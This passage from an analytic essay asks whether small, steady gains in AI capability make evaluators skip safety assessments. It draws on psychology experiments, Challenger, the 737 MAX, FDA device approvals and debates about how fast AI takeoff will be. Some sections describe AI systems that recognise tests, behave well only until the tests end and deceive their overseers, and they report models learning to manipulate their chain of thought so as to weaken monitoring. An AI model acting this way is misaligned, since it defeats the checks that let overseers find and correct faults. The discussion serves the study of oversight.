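
The result also suggests that a threshold can come from how someone measures a change. A developer can report the same progress as a gradually rising score or as a list of dangerous tasks that the model can and can't complete. The list should provoke more concern when an entry changes, but it gives no warning before then. Similarly, a record of whether a lake froze each winter doesn't show warming while the lake still freezes every year, even though temperature readings would.

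Writers on this subject, including Gino and Bazerman, often compare people to a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils, but real frogs try to get out as the water becomes uncomfortably warm.

### Getting away with it

KR's other worry was that each safe step reassures people about the next. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested a version of this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), using near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. They asked students and space industry workers to evaluate the manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission who, under time pressure, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem but luck saved the mission, and in a third, the spacecraft was lost through bad luck.

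The manager made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and well above the unlucky one. Dillon and Tinsley also asked people to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible storm. Everyone was told the same odds of failure, but those who knew that earlier drives had come through similar conditions unharmed felt the drive was less dangerous and were more willing to take the risk.

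These experiments resemble the work of a research team more closely than the ones with pennies or tweets. Some participants had technical jobs, and the fault they excused was a skipped assessment. NASA's launches before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger are a real example of the same pattern. For AI, the experiments suggest that a team could assign the same probability of disaster to the tenth model as to the first and still feel less need to act on it.

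In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who thought of a hurricane as a disaster that had not happened took fewer precautions afterwards. People took more when the description made it vivid that disaster had almost happened. So an incident report that explains how close the harm came may do more to encourage caution than one that records a successful recovery.

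Habituation also occurs when the danger stays constant. In *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, Namgyun Kim, Brian Anderson and Changbum Ahn (2021) had people sweep a virtual road while construction vehicles moved behind them. Over time, participants looked round for the vehicles less often. A simulated accident made them more watchful again. A glance takes two seconds, whereas a risk assessment may take months, but this is one of the few experiments to measure how often people check, which is what KR's "every time" is about. It also suggests that repetition alone can make people check less often, even if no step is larger or more dangerous than the last.

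### Bribes, small and large

The best-known evidence on the other side concerns people's own wrongdoing. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which severe bribery was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly than when a smaller bribe had come first.

The Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up* describes the first experiment. Eighty-six students played construction bosses bidding against a rival for a $120,000 contract awarded by a public official. In the abrupt condition, they could take the official on a private holiday, which gave them the advantage in every later round. In the gradual condition, they could invite the official to a banquet for a partial advantage, and later add the holiday for the full one. The total cost was the same in both conditions.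 According to the paper, as quoted by Vice, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt condition.

Odds 4.82 times higher mean that the abrupt group was less than 4.82 times as likely to offer the severe bribe. For example, if 20% of the gradual group had ended up offering it, their odds would be 1 to 4, and about 55% of the abrupt group would have offered it. The pattern held in a second study with an extra condition in which the second bribe was milder than the first, in a third where players earned real money, and in a fourth where real people filled every role. Players in all four studies rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so those who offered the severe bribe knew it was worse.

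Two of the researchers, writing with Daniel Yudkin in Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, suggest that people find it easier to excuse a single lapse than a string of them. There may be a plainer reason as well. A player on the gradual route had to decide to bribe twice. Suppose a player accepts any bribe on offer with probability p, independently each time. The abrupt route then leads to severe bribery with probability p and the gradual route with probability p², and the odds on the abrupt route are higher by a factor of

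1 + 1/p

At p = 60% the factor is about 2.7, and at 26% it is about 4.8. Real choices are not independent, and a banquet is easier to accept than a holiday, so this can't fully explain the effect. But a second chance to say no could produce much of it without any special psychology of gradual change.

Köbis's result could be true even if Gino and Bazerman's had been sound, because small steps could make people less attentive to someone else's conduct while giving them more chances to stop their own. The penny-jar participants were watching another person, whose estimates kept rising whatever the participants signed. In the construction scenario, things got worse only through the bosses' own choices.

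That can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes drift into worse behavior through their own actions too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports experiments in which participants could cheat on a task while the researchers secretly matched their answers to their worksheets. Participants cheated at twice the rate of the others if their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* gives a common explanation, that each bad act weakens a person's moral sensitivity and makes the next one easier. The results may differ from those of the bribery game because the temptation grew by itself, without anyone having to pay for a banquet to reach the next level.

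At an AI developer, managers act by deciding to train the next model, and testers watch the results. The bribery experiments give some reason to hope that small steps mean more chances to stop if each step needs a new decision from someone who could refuse, but little reason if the next model arrives on schedule unless someone objects. Even when each step needs a new decision, they may give little reason for hope, because bribery feels wrong to the person doing it, and most engineers don't feel that way about a slightly better model.

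### Standards that tighten

All the drift so far has been towards leniency, but standards can also become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue, even when they were warned about this or paid to stay consistent.

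The same thing happened with threatening faces and, more relevant here, with research proposals. Participants judged whether proposals were ethical, much as a review committee would. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject ones they would earlier have passed. The effect also ran in reverse with the dots. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

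Whether AI testers become stricter or more tolerant would depend on what they had been seeing lately. If each model behaves a little better than the last, they will probably start flagging faults they used to ignore. If dangerous abilities turn up in more and more test results, a result that would have alarmed them two years ago will probably look typical. A series of capability gains is more likely to make them more tolerant, unless safeguards improve just as fast.

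### Judging a series of small capability gains

Together, the more reliable of these studies predict that someone who judges each new model by impression will compare it with recent ones and react to the pace of change. They will feel safer after each release that causes no harm, even when only luck prevented it. They will also pay more attention when a test result changes from "can't" to "can" than when a score rises, even if the underlying improvement is the same. This broadly matches KR's account, though the evidence is stronger for what people notice and feel than for whether they would order an assessment.

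The prediction is much weaker for a team that works from written records. Nearly all the drift in these studies came from people relying on memory or on a feel for the task, and testers need these less when they have the last fully assessed model's results on the same page. Records may still help only so much, since neither warnings nor money kept the standards of Levari's participants fixed. But those participants had no reference dot to look back at, while a laboratory can keep earlier results for comparison.

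A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show professional evaluators results from a series of ten models and ask whether each new model they see needs a full assessment. One group would compare each model only with its predecessor, a second would also see the last model that had been fully assessed, and a third would see only the first and tenth models. If KR is right about the psychology, the first group should ask for the fewest assessments and spend the least time on each decision. If the problem is mainly the baseline evaluators use for comparison, the second group should do nearly as well as the third.

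## Approving changes one at a time: the Space Shuttle, the 737 MAX and heart devices

One of the best-known cases of gradual drift happened at NASA, the US space agency, even though it kept detailed written records, which should make drift easier to notice. After nearly every space shuttle flight, engineers recovered the booster rockets from the sea and measured the damage to their seals to a thousandth of an inch. NASA also held reviews before every launch. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

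### Damage to Challenger's seals

The boosters came in steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, kept burning gas from escaping at each joint, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. The second ring was a backup for the first. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

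On the Space Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Gas eroded at least one ring on 12 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. An appendix by the Rogers Commission traces how pre-launch reviewers assessed each case.

| Flight | Launched | Deepest erosion (inches) | Treatment in the launch reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 0.053 | No discussion before the next flight |
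| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 0.040 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | 0.034 | Discussed at a lower level, absent from the top review |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 0.046 | "Allowable" |
| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 0.038 | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D | Apr 1985 | 0.068 | No mention in any review |
| 51-B | Apr 1985 | 0.171 | Problem presented as "closed" |
| 51-G | June 1985 | 0.023 | No mention in any review |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
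| 61-A | Oct 1985 | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B | Nov 1985 | 0.039 | No anomalies, according to the top review |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 0.011 | No anomalies, according to the top review |

Erosion occurred on only one of the first nine flights but on eleven of the next fifteen. NASA probably caused part of the increase. Before launch, technicians tested each joint for leaks by pumping air into it, and over time they raised the pressure to make the test more reliable. The air could blow holes in the putty, and the holes then focused hot gas on the rings. As the test pressure on one type of joint rose in two stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage to those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew the higher pressure could make erosion more likely, but they accepted that risk because they wanted to be sure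 that the joints passed the test.

The word "acceptable" first appeared in March 1984, based on Thiokol's estimate that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held, so the margin was about 5%. In June 1985 engineers took apart a joint from flight 51-B and found erosion of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the estimated maximum. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the backup ring.

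Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, responded with a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to stop a flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The explanation was that the leak test on 51-B had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal, and that testing at higher pressure would prevent a repeat. In January 1986 somebody mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, and Challenger launched without a recorded waiver.

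The damage on 51-B also made later damage look ordinary. The damage on flight 61-A, at 0.075 inches, was deeper than on any other flight except 51-B, yet reviewers could truthfully describe it as within their experience. The baseline had moved again, this time because one alarming result widened the range of results that no longer caused alarm.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return seemed to justify relaxing the standard a little. The safe returns were weak evidence that the Shuttle was safe, because even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%.

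NASA also missed a pattern in its own data. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay because cold makes rubber slower to spring back into a gap. The managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, saw damage at both low and high temperatures, and found no clear trend. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage to the joints between booster segments on 3 of the 20 flights launched with the joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four launched at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The joint temperature for Challenger's last launch was 31°F.

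### Vaughan's explanation

The Commission blamed poor communication and managers who accepted growing risks. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from a similar view and searched NASA documents at the US National Archives for broken rules. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she reports that the actions that looked like violations had followed NASA's rules. A launch constraint, for example, required an extra review but did not ground the shuttle. A waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place, but the Commission had taken "waive" to mean "ignore".

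Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. At NASA it had five steps: engineers found a sign of danger, officials acknowledged it, engineers studied it, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The first time officials accepted a risk, they set a numerical standard, which became a precedent after the shuttle flew successfully.

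The danger signs were also hard to read at the time because, as Vaughan writes in *System Effects*, they were mixed, weak or routine. They were mixed when undamaged flights followed a damaged one, as in late 1984, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. They were weak when the cause seemed unlikely to recur. The damage on flight 51-C was severe, but it followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and few people expected such cold again. They were routine by late 1985, when damage was so common that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted.

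People higher up saw less of the detail. In February 1985 Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that named cold as a factor, but the version that reached the top review was one page long and did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's layers hid how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it. The Rogers Commission considered it highly unlikely that the people who approved the launch would have done so had they known all the facts. Vaughan doubts that more information would have been enough. The engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves written the earlier analyses that called the erosion acceptable.

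Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, read Vaughan's manuscript and objected, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint is fair, because in July 1985 he had warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in a memo of a possible catastrophe and the loss of human life. Vaughan replies that "catastrophe" was an official category at NASA, shared by more than 700 shuttle parts, so the memo sounded less urgent to insiders than it does now. That explains why readers discounted the warning, but it doesn't show that they were right to do so.

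Challenger only partly supports KR's claim that people take small steps without evaluating them. NASA still held its formal reviews before every flight, but they became less thorough. Reviewers misread some of the evidence and overlooked some of it, and they never discussed the damage on two flights.

Two other details fit KR's account better. Vaughan found that NASA always stopped flying to fix a problem that was clearly a threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but kept flying with ambiguous ones. And the temperature at the last launch was a jump, 22°F below anything the boosters had flown in before. Because this danger was new, 34 people assessed it in a special teleconference, though the launch still went ahead. No gradual increase in erosion had prompted such a meeting.

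Challenger is a poor comparison for AI in one respect, because the shuttle was not becoming more powerful. NASA kept flying much the same machine with a recurring fault, so the case is mainly evidence about repeating a risk, as are the experiments in which people excused a spacecraft manager after a lucky escape.

After the Challenger accident, NASA changed its review rules, tracked anomalies more closely and put astronauts into management, but these reforms did not prevent a second case. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on its way back to Earth. Foam had been coming loose for years, and engineers had grown used to it. Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation, which found that NASA had never given its safety office the independent authority the Challenger commission had called for.

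### A change that did not trigger a new assessment

Boeing's 737 MAX more closely fits the claim that people skip assessments of small changes. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had applied to have the MAX approved as a change to the 737, whose existing approval dated from 1967, rather than as a new aeroplane. Under the US Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that does this must generally show that the parts it changed, and any parts those changes affect, meet current standards. Much of the rest can keep its earlier approval. This saved Boeing time and money, and it spared airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators.

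The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was pitched steeply upwards. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The first version activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when two kinds of sensor agreed, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

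In 2016 test pilots found a similar handling problem at low speed, where the air pushes less strongly on the tail and the stabilizer has to move further. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on each activation to 2.5 degrees. The low-speed version also needed only one kind of sensor, and on each flight it used just one sensor of that kind. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push it down, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the stabilizer could move just under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two activations were enough to move it as far as it could go.

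According to the same report, the safety analysis that Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, still put the limit at 0.6 degrees. An FAA spokesman told the New York Times that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruise. The FAA therefore had a trigger for reassessment, but it was based on the wrong measure. The change was modest by that measure, even though it more than quadrupled how far a faulty sensor could move the tail each time.

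Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. But the tests did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause this, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. A faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which the pilots in the simulator never had to deal with all at once.

An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification in 2019. It concluded that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked to have assessed it properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately. The panel's own report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), also criticised the Changed Product Rule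 itself, finding that the process had not dealt adequately with cumulative effects or with how the systems worked together. It recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

Congress took up much of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which required the FAA to start revising the rule along those lines and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including later changes to it. The FAA (2022) lists the original software's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabilizer among the safety problems it reviewed. Boeing's redesigned version compares two sensors, acts once per event and cannot push harder than a pilot can pull back.

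Approval by small changes was only one of the causes of the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Withholding information can also defeat the assessment of an entirely new aircraft, but it is easier to do when a regulator is assessing a revision to a system it has already looked at.

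### Fifty supplements to one approval

Challenger and the 737 MAX can't show how often step-by-step approval goes wrong, because governments don't hold inquiries into changes that worked. Medical devices are more informative, since US regulators keep lists of approvals and recalls.

A new high-risk implant, such as a pacemaker, needs premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally backed by clinical trials. The manufacturer can then alter the device by filing supplements to that approval. Some supplements cover changes to a label or a factory process, and others cover what doctors would regard as a new model.

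*FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements that the FDA granted from 1979 to 2012 for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar heart devices. The median original approval had 50 supplements. Of all supplements, 37%, or more than 2,000, changed the device's design.

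The researchers also looked at 64 supplements the FDA approved between 2010 and 2012 through a route meant for significant changes. Only 15 of them, or 23%, included new data from human patients. The other 49 may have been supported by good laboratory tests, and many changes don't need a clinical trial. Still, a patient could receive a device whose design had changed many times since the original trial.

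The Sprint Fidelis shows how this can go wrong. Medtronic made this lead, the wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, thinner than earlier models. The FDA approved it in 2004 as a supplement, without a trial in patients. Some of the leads fractured, which could give a patient painful, unnecessary shocks or stop the defibrillator from working when it was needed. Medtronic withdrew the lead in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000.

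A trial before approval might well have missed the problem. At the time of the recall, Medtronic reported that 97.7% of the leads were still working after 30 months, compared with 99.1% for an older model. A trial would need roughly 1,250 patients in each group and two and a half years of follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. As in the earlier cost model, skipping an assessment does little harm when the assessment would probably miss the fault, and close monitoring after release may then do more good.

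Most medical devices that need FDA review go through 510(k) clearance, an easier route in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval* (Dubin et al., 2021) examines recalls of devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Manufacturers recalled 10.7% of the 28,246 devices with 510(k) clearance and 27.1% of the 310 that had gone through full premarket approval.

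The devices that were assessed more thoroughly were therefore recalled more often. That doesn't mean the assessment was useless, because the FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest products, and a fault in a pacemaker is more likely to force a recall than a fault in a wheelchair. Differences in risk also complicate comparisons of AI models.

About nine in ten devices cleared by similarity had no recall during the study. The causes of recalls range from a misprinted label to a series of deaths, so the share of devices that seriously harmed patients is smaller than 10.7%, although some faults may have gone undetected. The figures don't show how many recalls a fuller assessment would have prevented. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar changes that differed only in how thorough their assessment was.

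### Applying the pattern to AI laboratories

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI laboratories are prone to the drift that Vaughan described. They compare the laboratories with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and identify four mechanisms that they also see in AI.

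Production pressure shifts the burden of proof. NASA's engineers ended up having to show that a launch was unsafe, when the organisation should have had to show that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues think competition between laboratories, and between the United States and China, has a similar effect. Past success also creates false assurance, so each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Structural secrecy can keep a safety team's findings from the people who decide on a release. Finally, oversight loses its independence. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the FAA was supposed to supervise, and AI developers largely write, run and enforce their own safety policies.

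Barkett and colleagues base their case that this is already happening on public statements by departing safety researchers, how developers revise their policies, and the gap between test scores and safety in use. They accept that the same facts would fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They say they chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them so fully, and that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure.

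That second concession is damaging because studying disasters alone can't show how well the four mechanisms predict them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of organisations working with dangerous technology will have a disaster, and that 90% of those show all four mechanisms. If 80% of the other organisations show them too, finding the mechanisms at a laboratory raises its estimated risk only from 1% to about 1.1%. If just 10% of the others show them, the estimate rises to about 8%. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as evidence that the problem is general, but it also suggests that the mechanisms are common in organisations that mostly avoid catastrophe.

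Vaughan found the phrase "acceptable risk" on NASA's paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle, because the vehicle was experimental and came back with anomalies on every mission. NASA accepted many of these anomalies, and two kinds each destroyed a shuttle. NASA was usually right about individual faults, but its procedure still produced an unacceptable result over the whole programme. A policy of routinely approving small changes can therefore be dangerous even when most of the changes are harmless.

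The analogy is imperfect in other ways, and some of the differences make AI look worse. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but dangerous behaviour in an AI model is harder to define and easier to miss. A good record is also weaker evidence of safety when each new model has new abilities. However, AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss these risks openly, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that NASA and Boeing did less of both. They doubt that awareness is enough if the incentives stay the same, but admit this is hard to verify.

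The word "deviance" also implies a norm to deviate from. NASA began with a design in which hot gas never touched the O-rings, so anyone who looked back could see how far the agency had moved from it. AI laboratories are young and have no settled standard of that kind, so it is hard to tell whether a policy that exempts small changes from full assessment is a sensible rule or the first stage of drift.

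Barkett and colleagues warn that extra rules alone are unlikely to be enough, because people normalize deviance while following the rules. The Challenger disaster supports this. NASA had a numerical limit on erosion, and when flight 51-B exceeded it, the formal constraint took effect as intended. But nobody independent of the launch schedule had the power to keep the constraint in place until the joint was fixed. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving such power to safety staff who do not report to the managers under pressure to ship. They also recommend that developers produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models, instead of relying on how the last one behaved.

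The paper proposes a test that doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Researchers could collect successive versions of each developer's safety policy and see what happened just before each change. Revisions should follow new information about safety if developers are learning, or competitive events such as a rival's release if they are drifting. Drift should also make the wording more permissive. Timing may not clearly distinguish learning from drift, since a rival's release can also reveal something about safety, so whether each change tightens or loosens the policy would probably be better evidence.

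## Why a sudden jump may be more dangerous even if it is examined

Suppose KR is right that researchers would examine a sudden jump in AI capability more carefully than a small step. The jump could still be more dangerous, because a careful study of an unfamiliar system may miss more than a hasty look at a familiar one. KR thought small steps were probably safer overall partly because a system much like its predecessors is easier to reason about.

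### Tests made for weaker systems

Testers mostly decide which dangers to look for by watching what today's systems can nearly do. If a model almost manages to break into a small computer network, they build a larger network to test the next model. This works while each model is only a little stronger than the last. After a jump, a model may pass every existing test, leaving testers unable to tell how far its abilities exceed what they can measure. It may also have abilities that nobody thought to test.

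Testing could fail completely if the new system is good at deception. Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), describes this possibility in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). Kulveit thinks many disagreements about AI safety depend on whether people expect true breaks in AI's development or only periods of rapid progress. Those who expect a break think that a system may have bad aims before it but can't hide them well, and that afterward the system understands its overseers so well that they can't notice the deception. In their view, safety techniques that worked before the break usually fail after it.

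A system like that could recognise a test and behave well until the test ended, so doubling the number of tests might achieve little. In the earlier cost model, d (the chance that an assessment prevents the harm) would be low, and extra spending would barely raise it.

OpenAI has already run into a mild form of this problem. Its main approach to monitoring its models is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Because the decline is gradual, OpenAI can look for other methods while this one still partly works, whereas a sudden jump might have made it useless all at once.

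### Nothing in between to learn from

Kulveit's main argument for continuity is that it implies systems "somewhere in between", such as ones that try to deceive people but do it badly. In Kulveit's toy example, a developer keeps checking a model during training on "tripwire" tasks designed to reveal deception. If progress is continuous, the model can't go from hopeless at deception to lethal in one training step, so at some point it will try to deceive and mostly fail. Researchers can then test their ideas on a real case, which may also persuade sceptics, and the developer can slow or stop the training. If there is a true break in progress, the tripwires detect nothing until it is too late.

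In-between systems may also help people supervise AI that is much more capable than humans. People could align a system of roughly their own ability, then use it to help align its successor. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), a LessWrong post by two writers who tried to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy, gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. The method requires each gap in capability to be small enough for the helper to understand its successor. After a large jump, the best available helper might understand the new system no better than people do.

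Paul Christiano expects somebody to build a crude AGI first, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one. He thinks the crude version would have almost as much impact as a better one, so AI would transform the world well before anyone built the most powerful systems, and people would have time to practise. He thinks this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But if this forecast about the technology is wrong, people will not have that time to practise.

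### One team's judgement

When AI advances gradually, several companies usually have models of similar ability, and outsiders can study this year's models before next year's arrive. A jump can put one team far ahead of everyone else, so that preventing harm from the new system depends on that team's judgement alone. KR called this a gamble on that team's ability to prevent disaster.

Even a very good team's judgement is less reliable than several teams' judgements combined. Suppose a system has a dangerous fault that any one team would miss 10% of the time. If three teams examined systems with the same fault, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.1% if their mistakes were independent. Real teams share methods and assumptions, however, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes. If half of each team's misses came from a blind spot shared by all three, the chance would be about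 5%. That is still half the risk with one team, but a team that has jumped ahead alone doesn't get this reduction.

The team that jumps first may also be the one with the worst judgement. If ten teams could each make the same dangerous jump, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Even if nine teams study the danger properly and hold back, the tenth can still make the jump. The most optimistic team would also be the first to take small steps, but a mistake about a small step is more likely to leave everyone a chance to recover.

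Although a sudden jump makes everything depend on one decision, concentrating development in one project does not always make that decision worse. The 2023 post on OpenAI's strategy acknowledges that slow, continuous progress would probably involve more developers and put powerful models in more hands. One project with a large lead is easier to watch, and it can stop and check because nobody is close behind. A careful team in that position may be safer than ten careless ones in a race.

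### Time for outsiders to react

Governments tend to regulate in response to problems, and they need time to draft and pass rules. According to the 2023 post, a year in which powerful systems already exist is therefore worth more to them than a year beforehand, when they would have to guess what to regulate. Safety researchers also benefit from such a year because they can experiment on the systems they are worried about. A sudden jump may leave both groups very little of this time.

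KR also expected gradual progress to make it more obvious that a project was heading towards danger, so that outsiders could impose controls. How much this helps depends on how well outsiders respond. KR pointed out that pollution rules had reduced acid rain but had not prevented climate change, and found the response to Covid-19 discouraging.

Progress can also be continuous and still too fast for outsiders to keep up with. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but you wouldn't want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

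Developers might cause a jump by trying to be careful. If they stop training large models while chips keep improving, the first model after the pause can use far more computation than the last one before it. The capacity that builds up unused during the pause is called a compute overhang. If available computation doubled every year, a three-year pause would end with eight times as much. The 2023 post gives this as a reason to use spare capacity as it appears, although its two writers don't fully accept the strategy. One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. That seems right, but developers could still avoid making a jump bigger, for instance by ending a pause in stages.

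### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has a policy, based on the argument for small steps, of releasing models one after another and learning from each. In a 2023 passage quoted in Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the company said it wanted to deploy weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a single sudden moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". OpenAI argued that people who expect a sudden moment can only rehearse for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. Its example was its delayed release of the language model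 GPT-2 in 2019. It said that people who expect a series of systems can learn from the current one how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped to plan the GPT-2 release, praised most of the document but publicly objected that its passage on GPT-2 rewrote history. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden AGI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He also felt that the passage treated concerns as alarmist and implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and should otherwise keep shipping.

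OpenAI's document does not set that standard, and in places it recommends the opposite. It says the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and it warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also allows for limiting a dangerous model to trusted users or keeping it in a controlled setting. So Brundage's charge doesn't fit the document as a whole.

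It fits the GPT-2 passage better. OpenAI called the caution of 2019 "outsized" and linked it to a view of AGI that it had since given up, which suggests that anyone who now asks for similar caution is relying on an outdated theory. And if releasing models improves safety, anyone who wants to delay a release has to justify the delay. OpenAI could have avoided this by specifying what evidence of safety it would need before each release, but the document leaves that to a separate policy.

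Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that gradual release works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from earlier ones. Gradual release is safe only if the steps are small, so a developer that relies on it has to check their size.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, published a harsher reply. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) notes that "continuous" normally means in line with the past trend, and that a trend can be both predictable and disastrous. OpenAI itself expected the world to change more than it has since the 1500s, starting within a few years.

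The MIRI author also questions OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help to solve alignment. As AI improves, it approaches both the level at which it could help and the level at which it could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where either level is, or whether they differ. If the dangerous level comes first, small steps will still reach it before AI can help. The author therefore thinks a company that believes its product could cause human extinction has to show that it won't.

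OpenAI has recently expressed more concern about jumps. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that if AI continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", with AI increasingly driving its own development. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards.

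This is partly a return to an idea in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which suggested that leading developers might one day need to limit how fast they increased the computation used for new models. OpenAI also hasn't abandoned learning from each system, since Pachocki wants developers to build the case for safety step by step. But he would make further scaling depend on confidence in safety, which puts more of the burden of proof on the developer than the GPT-2 passage did.

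### Smooth progress across a threshold

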